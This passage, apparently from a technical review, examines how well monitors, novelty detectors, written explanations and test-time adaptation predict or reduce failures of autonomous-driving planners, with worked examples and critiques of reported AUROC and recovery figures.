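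The four planners in the test receive a map and the positions of road users, not camera images. REDOUBT uses each planner's latent features to measure how familiar a scene is. It learns a step-by-step transformation between the features of familiar scenes and a simple known distribution. Running a new scene's features backwards through this transformation estimates their probability, and REDOUBT marks the scene as out-of-distribution if this probability is low.

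For the plan, REDOUBT learns to predict a danger score much like the collision loss. It covers the car with circles of radius R and measures the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle. Each circle adds

max( 0, e^( R − d ) − 1 )

to the score. For a circle with a radius of 1 metre, an obstacle 1.2 metres from the centre adds nothing, one at 0.9 metres adds 0.11, and one at 0.5 metres adds 0.65. A similar score covers leaving the drivable area. REDOUBT then combines its prediction with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths. The training labels come from geometry, so it can learn without a large collection of crashes.

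REDOUBT was tested on nuPlan, a driving dataset and simulator with 73 labelled types of scenario. The more common half of the types, which make up 95% of the data, counted as familiar. In closed-loop tests where other road users reacted to the car, REDOUBT predicted failures clearly better than the planner's confidence alone, with an average AUROC of 0.757 versus 0.657 for collisions that were the car's fault and 0.795 versus 0.671 for leaving the drivable area. However, a threshold that caught 95% of the collisions also raised an alarm in 58% of cases without such a collision.

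The full system recognised 90.5% of unsafe scenes, but Wang and colleagues count every unfamiliar scene as unsafe, even if the car drives through it without a violation. Unfamiliar scenes without a violation account for 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points, unfamiliar scenes with a violation for 78.6, and familiar scenes with a violation for only 1.2. A monitor that flagged only unfamiliar scenes could therefore have scored nearly as well. The 90.5% figure is also hard to interpret without the combined system's false-alarm rate, which must be at least as high as that of either check alone if either can raise an alarm.

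### Forecasting a safety measure

All these monitors evaluate a plan that the car may soon replace. A planner updates its path several times a second, so a later plan can correct a poor one. A series of acceptable plans can also bring the car steadily closer to the edge of the road. Kuhn's trajectory classifier dealt with this by comparing successive plans. Another option is to forecast the combined result of the steering decisions directly.

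Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, did this for lane keeping. Their safety measure is

y(t) = | distance from the centreline | − 5 metres

The value of y is negative while the car is within the limit and reaches zero when the car is 5 metres out, less than half a metre from the edge of the road. A forecasting network takes the recent values of y, the driving network's recent steering angles, and scene details such as the type and strength of the weather, and predicts a range of values for each of the next three seconds.

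The monitor raises an alarm if any forecast value reaches zero. Suppose the car is 3.2 metres from the centreline, and the middle forecasts for the next three seconds are 3.6, 4.1 and 4.6 metres, which trigger no alarm. If the forecast gives a 2.5% chance that the car will be more than 5.2 metres out in three seconds, a monitor that uses this upper value will raise an alarm. Engineers can therefore choose how sensitive the monitor is without retraining it.

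The driving test used 31 simulated laps that Stocco and colleagues had recorded for ThirdEye, with DAVE-2 driving in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. Sharifi and colleagues cut the laps into 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds and compared four forecasting networks. The typical error of the middle forecast was 20% to 23% of the measure's average size. In a second test, on an aircraft steering itself along a runway, the best network's error was about 1%. The aircraft data were far more extensive, with 1,996 runs of about 200 seconds each, which may explain part of the gap.

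DeepAR had the lowest median error in the car test, and it was the only network that didn't receive the driving network's steering angles. So the car's recent path was enough for a typical forecast, and the steering angles added little. The Temporal Fusion Transformer was best at the most cautious forecasts, which matter more for alarms. Sharifi and colleagues report that it was also the most accurate at predicting violations in the next few seconds.

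The car test was easier than a new drive would be. The networks trained on the earlier part of each episode and were tested on its last fifth, about 3.5 seconds, so they had already learned from the same drive in the same weather. The researchers also ended an episode wherever the car left the track, so these departures fell in the test portion. About a third of the test stretches contained a violation, a far higher share than in normal driving.

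The method also needs the car's true distance from the centreline, which a simulator provides exactly but a real car has to estimate, often from the same camera that the driving network uses. Lane position suits this kind of forecast because it changes smoothly. The distance to the nearest obstacle can drop from 40 metres to 5 in an instant when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and that drop can't be predicted from the distance's recent values.

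## Can a driving policy predict its own failures, or does it need a separate predictor?

To find evidence of a coming failure, RiskMonitor and REDOUBT use a planner's latent features, while Argus builds its own map of the scene and makes its own predictions.

One view is that a policy's failures can be predicted from its own internal values. A planner reduces several camera images to a few path points, and its internal values may contain signs of difficulty that are missing from the path, such as two equally likely predictions of what a cyclist will do. Using these values takes little extra computation because the policy has already calculated them.

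The main argument for a separate predictor is that a driving policy can be confident when it is wrong. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost, its internal values may look much as they would for a real signpost, and the networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake. A model trained on the policy's recorded errors doesn't inherit this confidence, because its labels come from what happened on the road.

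RiskMonitor combines the two, since it reads internal values but learns from recorded outcomes. It therefore helps to consider a predictor's inputs separately from its training data.

### Why wouldn't the policy simply avoid the error?

A policy's internal values may reveal that it is about to steer badly even when it can't steer well, because recognising trouble takes less information than finding the right action. Kuhn likewise argues that a system can sometimes detect a wrong decision when it can't make the right one.

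Suppose thick fog hides a bend that goes left in half of the scenes and right in the other half, so the correct steering angle is either −10 or +10 degrees. A driving network trained to minimise squared error outputs the average, 0, and is wrong by 10 degrees every time. A separate network given the same foggy image can predict the size of this error exactly, but neither network can determine which way to turn.

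Let y be the right angle, f(x) the policy's angle for image x, and e the error:

e = y − f(x)

If a predictor could forecast the average of e for a given image, engineers could add the forecast to f(x) and the policy would steer better. Good training removes most errors of this kind. But the average of e² can be predictable even when the average of e is zero, as in the fog example, where the average of e² is 100. Slowing down would help whichever way the road turns, but a network that outputs only a steering angle can't slow the car.

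Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, gave a similar explanation for SafeDAgger, which adds a safety classifier to a network that steers and brakes from a front camera image. The classifier only has to separate safe scenes from unsafe ones, which is simpler than choosing a steering angle for each. It might learn, for instance, that the policy can be trusted on empty roads but not on crowded ones.

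The classifier takes the output of the steering network's last convolutional layer, which summarises the image, and passes it through a few layers of its own. A scene counts as unsafe if the network's steering differs from a reference driver's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a squared difference above 0.0025). About 22% of the training images were unsafe by this rule.

Zhang and Cho tested the classifier on three new tracks in a racing simulator. Whenever it judged a scene unsafe, the reference driver, a rule-based program with exact data on the road and other cars, took over. With this help, the steering network scored perfectly on laps completed and damage. The reference driver was in control 7.1% of the time on empty tracks and 10.8% in traffic. The handovers were instant, and Zhang and Cho didn't compare the results with random handovers at the same rate. Their example images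 suggest that the classifier reacted mainly to other cars and sharp bends, so it may have recognised difficult scenes more than particular mistakes.

SafeDAgger also uses the alarms to choose which images the reference driver should label for further training. After three rounds, the steering network drove the test tracks perfectly without help. With the right training examples, the network could therefore avoid many of the errors that the classifier could predict. In another run, Zhang and Cho trained the classifier to predict deviations one second ahead and report a similar trend but give no figures.

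### Separate weights, separate data and separate sensors

A predictor can be separate from the policy in its weights, its training data or its sensors, and each removes different blind spots.

A separate network helps when the policy's network has discarded something important. SafeDAgger's classifier has its own final layers but depends on the steering network's image features. If the steering network has filtered out a faint lane marking, the classifier can't recover it. Hecker and colleagues' predictor processes the camera images with its own network, so it could still detect the marking. But two networks trained on the same recordings and labels can learn the same mistake.

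Training a failure predictor on data the policy hasn't seen addresses overconfidence, because the policy makes confident mistakes on new recordings that it rarely makes on its own training images. SafeDAgger's classifier uses only partly separate data, since it learns from the policy's training images plus an extra set. Extra recordings from the same fleet can't show how the policy behaves in situations the fleet has never encountered.

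Separate sensors help when the policy's input is poor. If low sun blinds the camera, every network that relies on it gets poor input, but radar may still detect the vehicle ahead. Kuhn trained a monitor for each sensor and gave less weight to sensors likely to give misleading data, which improved an object-detection network by 4.6%. But a pedestrian behind a parked van may be hidden from all of the car's sensors.

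An extra sensor also helps little when the policy detects a vehicle but responds badly, as DiffusionDrive did in nearly all its simulated collisions. A record of the planner's past mistakes seems more useful for those failures.

### Do internal values add anything to the output?

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) tests the main argument for monitoring a policy's internal representations. They studied VAD, a planner, and LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images.

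VAD had three monitors, all small networks of the same kind, trained on its errors while VAD stayed unchanged. The first received 512 internal values from the planning part of VAD's network. The second received only 24 numbers available from outside the network: nine for the vehicle's state, three for the route command, and 12 for the six points of the planned path. The third received both sets. For LaneSegNet, the monitor without internal access received a description of the predicted lanes, including their shape and confidence.

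The table gives the AUROC for each definition of failure.

| Failure | Internal values | Observable values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD: path more than 2 m from the human's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: path more than 1 m to the side after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: final direction more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: path within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
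| VAD: path touches the road boundary and the human's doesn't | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| LaneSegNet: lanes more than 0.5 m off on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |

An AUROC of 0.868 looks like strong support for internal monitoring. It measures marginal value, which is how well the internal values predict failure on their own. An engineer deciding whether to give a monitor internal access needs the incremental value, which is how much they add to what the monitor already receives:

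incremental value = AUROC( both ) − AUROC( observable values )

For the first row, this is 0.917 − 0.924, or −0.007. Extra inputs can lower a score because a small network may fit accidental patterns in them.

Advani and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from adding internal values. For LaneSegNet, the change in AUROC was −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Combining the two monitors' scores instead of their inputs gave a change of +0.007 (−0.002 to 0.015). These results allow for a small benefit but make a large one unlikely for these monitors.

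The choice of baseline can change whether access to internal values looks worthwhile. In another test, failure meant either a path more than 2 metres from the human's or a collision that the human's path avoided. The internal values scored 0.844, higher than a baseline using the vehicle's state and command (0.753) or one using the path and command (0.815). However, a baseline using state, path and command together scored 0.900.

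The comparison is partly circular when failure means distance from the human's path, because that distance depends on the planned path. At 15 metres per second, a plan that is 10% too fast is on average 2.6 metres ahead of the human over the six path points, which counts as a failure. At 5 metres per second, the same error puts it 0.9 metres ahead on average, which doesn't count. A monitor that receives the path can predict many failures from the path's length alone.

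To test for this, Advani and colleagues defined two kinds of failure using information that the monitor without internal access never receives. Passing too close to another road user is defined by the real positions of vehicles and pedestrians, and contact with the road boundary is defined by a map. Observable values still predicted boundary contact better than internal values, and adding internal values again gave no clear gain. For close passes, the two monitors scored almost the same, but the results table gives no combined score, so they could still be predicting different failures.

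The high scores for direction errors are also less impressive than they look, because the monitors had mostly learned to recognise turns, much as earlier predictors recognised junctions. Direction errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the route command alone scores 0.795. On sharply curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance.

The audit's results for LaneSegNet support training on recorded errors. A score for how unusual the model's internal features were had an AUROC of 0.729 with bird's-eye-view features and 0.679 with camera-image features. A network trained on LaneSegNet's errors, using the same features, reached 0.773 and 0.753. For VAD, unusual features of either kind predicted failure hardly better than chance.

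These results cover only two models, both tested only on recorded driving. Vehicle motion is known to be unusually informative on nuScenes, the dataset used for VAD, which may make the baseline there harder to beat. The monitors were simple, and a different network, or features from several moments in a row, might still reveal information missing from the output. The audit shows that a high score from internal values alone isn't a good reason to prefer them to the output, but it doesn't prove that internal values are useless.

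### One network that steers and scores its input

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*, went further than SafeDAgger by training one network both to steer and to recognise unfamiliar images. Like SelfOracle's autoencoder, the network compresses each camera image and then rebuilds it, here from 25 numbers. One of these is the steering command, learned from human driving, and training determines what the other 24 represent.

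The network rebuilds each image 20 times from slightly different versions of the 25 numbers. The novelty score then compares each pixel x with its average reconstruction and divides the difference by how much the reconstructions vary:

D = average over pixels of | x − mean( x′ ) | / √variance( x′ )

Unlike SelfOracle, this method gives less weight to a poor match where the network's reconstructions already vary, such as around other cars or at the horizon.

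The network trained on about three hours of driving around Boston. It flagged images above a threshold that 5% of the training images exceeded. When trained on daytime driving, it flagged 97% of night images, and it also flagged every image from a malfunctioning camera. This is good evidence that it recognises unfamiliar images, but Amini and colleagues didn't test whether the car would have steered badly at night.

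A second result is closer to failure prediction. The network's uncertainty averaged 0.017 for its worst steering predictions and 0.00093 for its best, an 18-fold difference. Most of the worst predictions were for images in which the car was at a sharp angle to the road, and such images were rare in the training data. Uncertainty also rose in sharper turns. Comparing only the best and worst predictions doesn't show how many errors an alarm based on uncertainty would catch or how often it would go off falsely.

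Combining the two tasks also made steering slightly worse. The steering loss on validation data was about 4.4, compared with 3.8 for an otherwise similar network that only steered. Amini and colleagues consider the uncertainty estimate worth this small increase in loss, but a separate monitor wouldn't have affected the steering.

### Do written explanations predict errors?

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and output a written reason, such as slowing down for a red light, followed by a path. The text usually explains the decision and doesn't rate the model's reliability, but it could reveal a coming error if it misdescribes the scene or contradicts the path.

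Some driving models generate a text explanation and a planned path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026). A sensible explanation can therefore accompany a bad plan.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing each model's explanation before the model produced a path. They subtracted the change in path caused by a paraphrase, to allow for the effect of wording, and compared the result with the change caused by blanking the cameras. For Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning of the text moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras. For AutoVLA and ORION, it moved the path only about 3% as much on average, while deleting the text or replacing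 it with filler moved the path about 16% as much.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found an even weaker link in Alpamayo 1.5. As long as the model had camera images or data on its recent motion, inserting contradictory reasons for braking, turning or accelerating left its path almost unchanged. Both studies found that the text has much less influence than the cameras, but they differ on whether it has any.

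Manalu and colleagues also checked whether paths went in the direction given in the text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases, but Alpamayo 1.5's did in 71 of 155. The Alpamayo 1.5 figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because it depends on whether the path ends to the left or right of the car's starting direction. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right.

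A policy that drives better doesn't necessarily explain its driving better. In the human evaluation of Alpamayo models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), reinforcement learning often improved the paths while the explanations stayed the same or got worse. The paper trains a planner with rewards for both an accurate path and an explanation that matches how the planner reached it.

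Confidence scores have not helped much so far. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about driving scenes and calculated a confidence score from each model's internal values. For Alpamayo 1.5, the score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.566 on driving-theory questions and 0.517 on questions about street scenes. A general-purpose model had the best result on these two sets, 0.670.

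A model can have well-calibrated confidence and still be unable to identify its errors. If it answers half the questions correctly and always gives a confidence of 50%, its confidence matches its accuracy but is the same for correct and incorrect answers. One of the five models had the lowest calibration error on the theory questions but an AUROC of 0.490, which is about chance level. These tests involve answering questions, so they are only indirect evidence about driving errors.

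Asking a model to state its confidence may not be a reliable way to predict its failures. In tests on general vision-language models, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence often barely changed when the reasoning before it changed. Training to improve calibration made the stated confidence even less connected to the reasoning.

A change in the explanation is more informative. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) added noise, fog or lighting changes to the camera images in 1,996 scenes and compared the outputs of Alpamayo R1, an earlier model, on the altered and clean images. When any word of the explanation changed, the planned path moved 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same.

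But a path that moves isn't necessarily worse. In dark images, 39% of explanations changed, while the average distance from the human driver's path rose by only 5 centimetres, from about 2 metres. The method also needs a clean version of the same image for comparison, which a car driving through fog doesn't have.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) has the most direct evidence on whether explanations predict unsafe plans. It examines 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Reviewers judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, usually because they described something that wasn't there or wasn't visible. Explanations were reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following a vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes. The plan was unsafe in eight of the 50 cases with an unreliable explanation and in nine of the other 100, so an unreliable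 explanation was at most a weak sign that the plan was unsafe.

A contradiction between a reliable explanation and the path was a stronger sign that the path was unsafe. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. If contradictions had nothing to do with safety, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 samples. Still, there were only nine unsafe paths, and one reviewer labelled most of the cases alone.

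Yu and colleagues then had other AI models check for contradictions, using the path's position relative to the lanes on a detailed map. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the check flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. The better of two SelfOracle versions flagged three unsafe plans and 16 safe ones. The contradiction check caught more failures with a similar number of false alarms, but the researchers had already removed the unreliable explanations by hand, which a car couldn't do.

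The check also has to keep up with a planner that produces a new path every tenth of a second. One judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds per path. Another, Jev 1.14, took about a tenth of a second and caught the same number of unsafe paths, but it wrongly flagged 38 of the 91 safe ones as unsafe.

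## What can a planner do when the scene is unlike its training data?

A planner is trained on a limited set of roads, weather and road users, and the car will eventually encounter others. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. A planner trained in Boston has to handle traffic that drives on the left in Singapore, and one trained in summer may have had no examples of snow. *Shifts* (2021), which presents a dataset that includes 600,000 scenes from Yandex's self-driving fleet, notes that fleets often face distribution shift when they start operating in a new location.

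*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested how unfamiliar scenes affect seven planners, using 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA situation and the other changes something, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The planners' average success rate fell from 63% on the standard routes to 48% on the altered ones.

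### Unfamiliar scenes and failures

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a scene is unlike the training data, while failure prediction estimates whether the policy is about to drive badly. A policy can drive well in an unfamiliar scene or badly in a familiar one, as these cases from Gerstenecker and colleagues' tests show.

| | Drives correctly | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | PlanT 2.0 steers round standard roadworks | TransFuser++ often fails at standard roadworks |
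| Unfamiliar scene | TransFuser++ stops at a stop sign partly covered by snow or stickers | TransFuser++ hits a wall that has a photograph of a road on it |

Even a perfect novelty detector would predict failures poorly here. TransFuser++ succeeded on 78.5% of the familiar routes and 61.1% of the unfamiliar ones. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar route and no others would catch 64% of its failures, but would also flag 44% of its successful drives. If only one route in 100 were unfamiliar, the same detector would catch less than 2% of the failures, because nearly all of them would happen on familiar routes.

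*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in image classification. The study simulated a perfect novelty detector and counted how many of a classifier's errors it would catch. In one set of tests, the new images showed kinds of object that the classifier had never learned, so it got all of them wrong. The detector caught those errors but missed the ones the classifier made on familiar images, which were typically more than 7% of the total. It did worse when the new images were altered versions of familiar ones. "Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. One change in brightness lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that flagged every brightened image would have raised false alarms on the 80% that the classifier still got right.

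The size of the visual change is a poor guide to the danger. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of objects, scored 100 out of 100 at standard roadworks and zero when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. A wall bearing a photograph of a road looks much like a road to a camera, so a novelty score based on the image might stay low until the crash.

### Robust imitative planning

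*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced robust imitative planning, which uses an ensemble of models both to detect an unfamiliar scene and to choose a safer path through it. Each model k learns from expert driving how likely an expert is to take path y in scene x. The model's score for the path is the logarithm of this likelihood, log q_k( y | x ), and a higher score means the path looks more like expert driving.

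As with the ensembles of steering networks, the warning signal is the variance between the models, here in their scores for a path:

u( y ) = variance over models k of log q_k( y | x )

To choose a path, the planner finds each path's lowest score from any model, then takes the path whose lowest score is highest:

y* = argmax over y [ min over k log q_k( y | x ) ]

The full version adds a term that favours paths ending near the car's destination. A second version replaces the minimum with an average:

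y* = argmax over y [ ( 1 / K ) × Σ log q_k( y | x ) ]

where K is the number of models.

Suppose three models trained in a town without roundabouts must plan a path through one, in a country where cars drive on the right. The table gives invented scores for three paths.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −2 | −8 | −3.7 | −8 | 9.6 |
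| Left, against the traffic | −6 | −1 | −7 | −4.7 | −7 | 6.9 |
| Right, round the island | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.3 | −5 | 0.2 |

Model 1 alone would drive over the island, and model 2 alone would turn into oncoming traffic. Averaging also chooses the island, because two high scores outweigh model 3's low one. The max-min rule chooses the right turn. Only model 3 ranks it first, but none assigns it a very low likelihood.

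The max-min rule can also go wrong. If model 3 had learned badly and gave the right turn a score of −9, the planner would turn left into oncoming traffic, because the left turn's lowest score is −7. Averaging would still choose the island. Filos and colleagues suggest rules that rely less on a single extreme score. Neither max-min nor averaging helps if all the models give the worst path the best score, which can happen when they share an error.

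The planner bases its warning signal on the variance of the path it has chosen. In the example, this variance is 0.2, so there would be no alarm even though the models disagree sharply about the other two paths. That makes sense if the right turn is safe, but it means the signal measures how much the models agree on the chosen path rather than how familiar the scene is.

### The CARNOVEL tests

To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA driving tasks that differ from the training data. Every planner learned from demonstrations in one simulated town and then drove through unusually angled turns, hills, roundabouts and a busy town. A trial succeeded if the car reached its destination without a crash or traffic violation.

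| How the planner scores a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Highest score from any model | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| Average score | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| Lowest score from any model | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

Both cautious rules, using the lowest score and using the average, beat a single model on every task, while relying on the most optimistic model worked very badly on roundabouts. The two cautious rules performed similarly, perhaps partly because the scores are logarithms. A path that scores 7 points lower is about 1,100 times less likely, so one very low score pulls the average down a long way. The gains on unusual turns are uncertain, with standard errors of 11 to 14 percentage points, but those on hills and roundabouts are clearer.

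Even so, more than half of the roundabout trials failed. The max-min rule can only choose the least objectionable path, which may still be a bad one if none of the models has learned to recognise a good path around a roundabout. Filos and colleagues show cases in which the planner detected an unfamiliar scene but failed to recover.

They also checked whether the signal gave warning of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty 4 seconds beforehand. The variance between models was a useful warning sign, but a single model's own likelihood was not. Four seconds is long enough for an automated car to brake and for many attentive drivers to react. But 50 crashes are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. If the signal missed five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

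The way a planner searches for a path also affects how well it handles unfamiliar scenes. Filos and colleagues had the planner choose from 64 fixed paths taken from the training data, which was 20 times faster than adjusting a path step by step. This worked equally well in familiar scenes but was useless in unfamiliar ones, presumably because an unfamiliar road can require a path that isn't among the 64.

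The results on real data are weaker evidence. On recorded drives from nuScenes, compared with a single model, the max-min rule reduced the distance between the end of the planned path and the human driver's position from 8.2 to 7.5 metres in Boston and from 8.9 to 8.1 metres in Singapore. The planner did not control the car in this test, and Filos and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't ensure the test scenes were unlike the training scenes.

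The variance signal has also done badly at detecting real shifts. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) reports results for two five-model versions of robust imitative planning on *Shifts*, where the task is to distinguish new cities and bad weather from the training conditions. The AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.51, barely better than guessing. The signal may still predict failures, because the models may predict traffic well even in a new city, but engineers can't rely on it to detect that conditions differ from the training data.

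### Asking an expert

When the planner can't find a good path, it can ask for one. The adaptive version of robust imitative planning works as follows:

1. The planner chooses a path and calculates the variance of its scores.
2. If the variance is below a threshold, the car follows the path.
3. If it is above the threshold, an expert demonstrates what to do, and the car follows the demonstration.
4. The planner stores the demonstration and updates its models before continuing.

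Engineers set the threshold on separate data to achieve a chosen miss rate. The method resembles SafeDAgger, except that SafeDAgger requests help when a classifier trained on past errors labels the scene unsafe. The adaptive planner requests help when its models disagree, so it needs no record of errors, but it won't request help when they all make the same mistake.

On the CARNOVEL tasks where the original method did worst, success rates rose with the number of demonstrations. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which has direct access to the simulator and responds instantly. A distracted person might not demonstrate anything useful before the car reaches a roundabout. Filos and colleagues also warn that the method needs many demonstrations and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, so a car that has just learned roundabouts might do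 worse at ordinary junctions.

### A detector that forecasts the past

De Vita and colleagues detect distribution shift in the part of the software that predicts where other road users will go. Nobody can check a prediction until the predicted time has passed, so their detector works on movements that have already happened. It takes the first half of a vehicle's recorded path, forecasts the second half, and compares the forecast with what the vehicle did.

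The score isn't the forecasting loss L itself. It is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to h, the internal values that enter the network's last layer:

S = ‖ ∂L / ∂h ‖

This measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the movement. A simplified case shows how it can differ from the loss. Suppose that the network forecasts a position μ with an expected error of σ metres, and the vehicle turns out to be at x. Leaving out a constant, the loss and its gradient with respect to the forecast position are

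L = ln( σ ) + ( x − μ )² / ( 2σ² )

∂L / ∂μ = ( μ − x ) / σ²

If the forecast is 1 metre off when σ is 2, the loss is 0.82 and the size of the gradient is 0.25. When σ is 0.5, the same error gives a loss of 1.31 and a gradient of size 4. The gradient is therefore much more sensitive than the loss to confident mistakes.

On *Shifts*, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method in the comparison and 0.51 for the loss alone. The score was also tested on another dataset, Argoverse, after left turns, right turns or fast driving had been removed from the training data. It detected the missing behaviour with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79, but the unfamiliar movements often produced smaller gradients than the familiar ones. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training had not converged properly. In such cases, an alarm set for high scores would go off mainly during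 familiar driving.

Unlike those two tests, a third involves driving failures. De Vita and colleagues trained driving policies in a simple traffic simulator and trained the detector on 10,000 collision-free drives. They compared its scores in 1,000 safe drives with its scores one second before impact in 1,000 collisions.

| Detector | Merge | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.958 |
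| Isolation forest | 0.991 | 0.679 | 0.911 |
| Autoencoder | 0.999 | 0.643 | 0.851 |

The autoencoder and the isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data, did nearly as well as the gradient score at merges, so those collisions must have been easy to recognise. The gradient score's advantage is clear only at intersections. It still separated the drives impressively well for a detector trained without any crashes, and calculating it took only 3 to 4 milliseconds.

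One second is very little warning, though. A car travelling at 10 metres per second is then 10 metres from the impact, and the stop in the left-turn example at the start needed 17.5 metres. The vehicles may also be moving abnormally by then. In De Vita and colleagues' roundabout example, the score peaks four steps, or 0.8 seconds, before the collision. Scores from 3 or 4 seconds before impact would be better evidence of whether the detector can prevent a crash.

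### Training the planner while it drives

Test-time training changes a network's weights during use, without an expert. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a planner called Hydra-MDP, which scores 8,192 fixed paths and follows the one with the highest score. Centaur takes 100 of these paths and groups them into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right. Each direction's share is the sum of its paths' scores divided by the total for all five directions. The uncertainty H is the entropy of these shares, which ranges from zero when one direction has the whole score to 1.61 when all five have equal shares. Before planning each new path, Centaur slightly adjusts the weights of the scoring layers in a way that would have lowered H in the previous four frames. In one roundabout scene, Hydra-MDP chose a path to the slight left that scored far higher than similar paths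 and would have led to a collision. After the update, the planner chose a path to the slight right.

The NAVSIM benchmark scores plans for recorded scenes by simulating the next 4 seconds. Centaur raised the average score from 90.3 to 92.6, close to the 94.8 of human drivers. It also raised scores in nine of ten categories of difficult scene. The exception was yielding, for example to pedestrians, where the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. That category has only 11 scenes, so the drop could be due to chance, but worse yielding is a harm to check for in a method that makes a planner more decisive.

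Lowering entropy makes the planner more certain, which improves the driving only if the planner already favored the right choice. Sima and colleagues show a scene in which the planner was confident in a wrong choice and the update did not change it.

They also tested whether entropy predicts failure, counting a plan that scored zero as a failure. A threshold of 0.8 caught 62.8% of failures and classified 73.6% of scenes correctly. Since 15.6% of the scenes in this test were failures, about 24% of the other scenes raised false alarms, and about one alarm in three was correct. The share of failures is puzzling, because a planner that scores zero in 15.6% of scenes can't average 90.3. Its scores for collisions and road departures imply that at most 4% of scenes were failures, in which case fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. The threshold also misses some cases where the planner is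 uncertain. If the planner splits all its probability evenly between two directions, H is only 0.69, which is too low to raise an alarm.

### Adapting perception and planning together

Centaur adjusts only the planning. If fog hides a vehicle, the planner needs better perception too. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, presented a method that adjusts both. It has two training signals:

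loss = perception entropy + λ × ( distance between predicted and actual position )²

The first term is high when the network's detections are uncertain. The method computes the second term by recalculating an earlier plan and comparing the car's current position with the position that plan set for this moment. The weight λ is 1 by default.

Each update changes only a small set of scaling values, on average about 0.01% of the network's parameters, and takes about 20 milliseconds. To limit the damage from a bad update, the method keeps each value within 0.005 of its running average. It also restores the previous values unless the update makes the earlier plan fit the car's actual position better.

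Fang and colleagues tested six planners on nuScenes recordings with added noise, fog, snow or brightness changes. They report how much of the resulting damage the method repaired:

recovery = ( error before adapting − error after adapting ) / ( error before adapting − error on clean images )

For example, severe noise raised UniAD's path error from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation lowered it to 1.25 metres, undoing 29.5% of the increase. The table gives averages over the six planners.

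| Condition | Recovery in path error | Recovery in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |

Adaptation recovered well under half of the lost performance in most conditions. The averages also slightly overstate the recovery. One planner recovered 94.8% under noise, but its error had risen by only about 2 centimetres. Excluding that planner, the average recovery in path error under noise is 25%.

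A more serious problem is that the feedback depends on a human driving. In nuScenes, a human drove the car, so comparing an earlier plan with the car's actual position shows how the plan differed from what a competent driver did. When the planner is in control, the car goes roughly where the plan sent it. A plan that leads steadily towards a parked lorry would match the car's movement almost perfectly, and the second term would have little to correct.

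Fang and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test of five planners on ten simulated routes under severe noise. The average driving score improved for all five. Collisions fell for three, most for TransFuser++, which crashed on four routes instead of seven. But only two planners completed more routes successfully. Where the researchers tried several configurations, they reported the best one.

### When adapting is itself a risk

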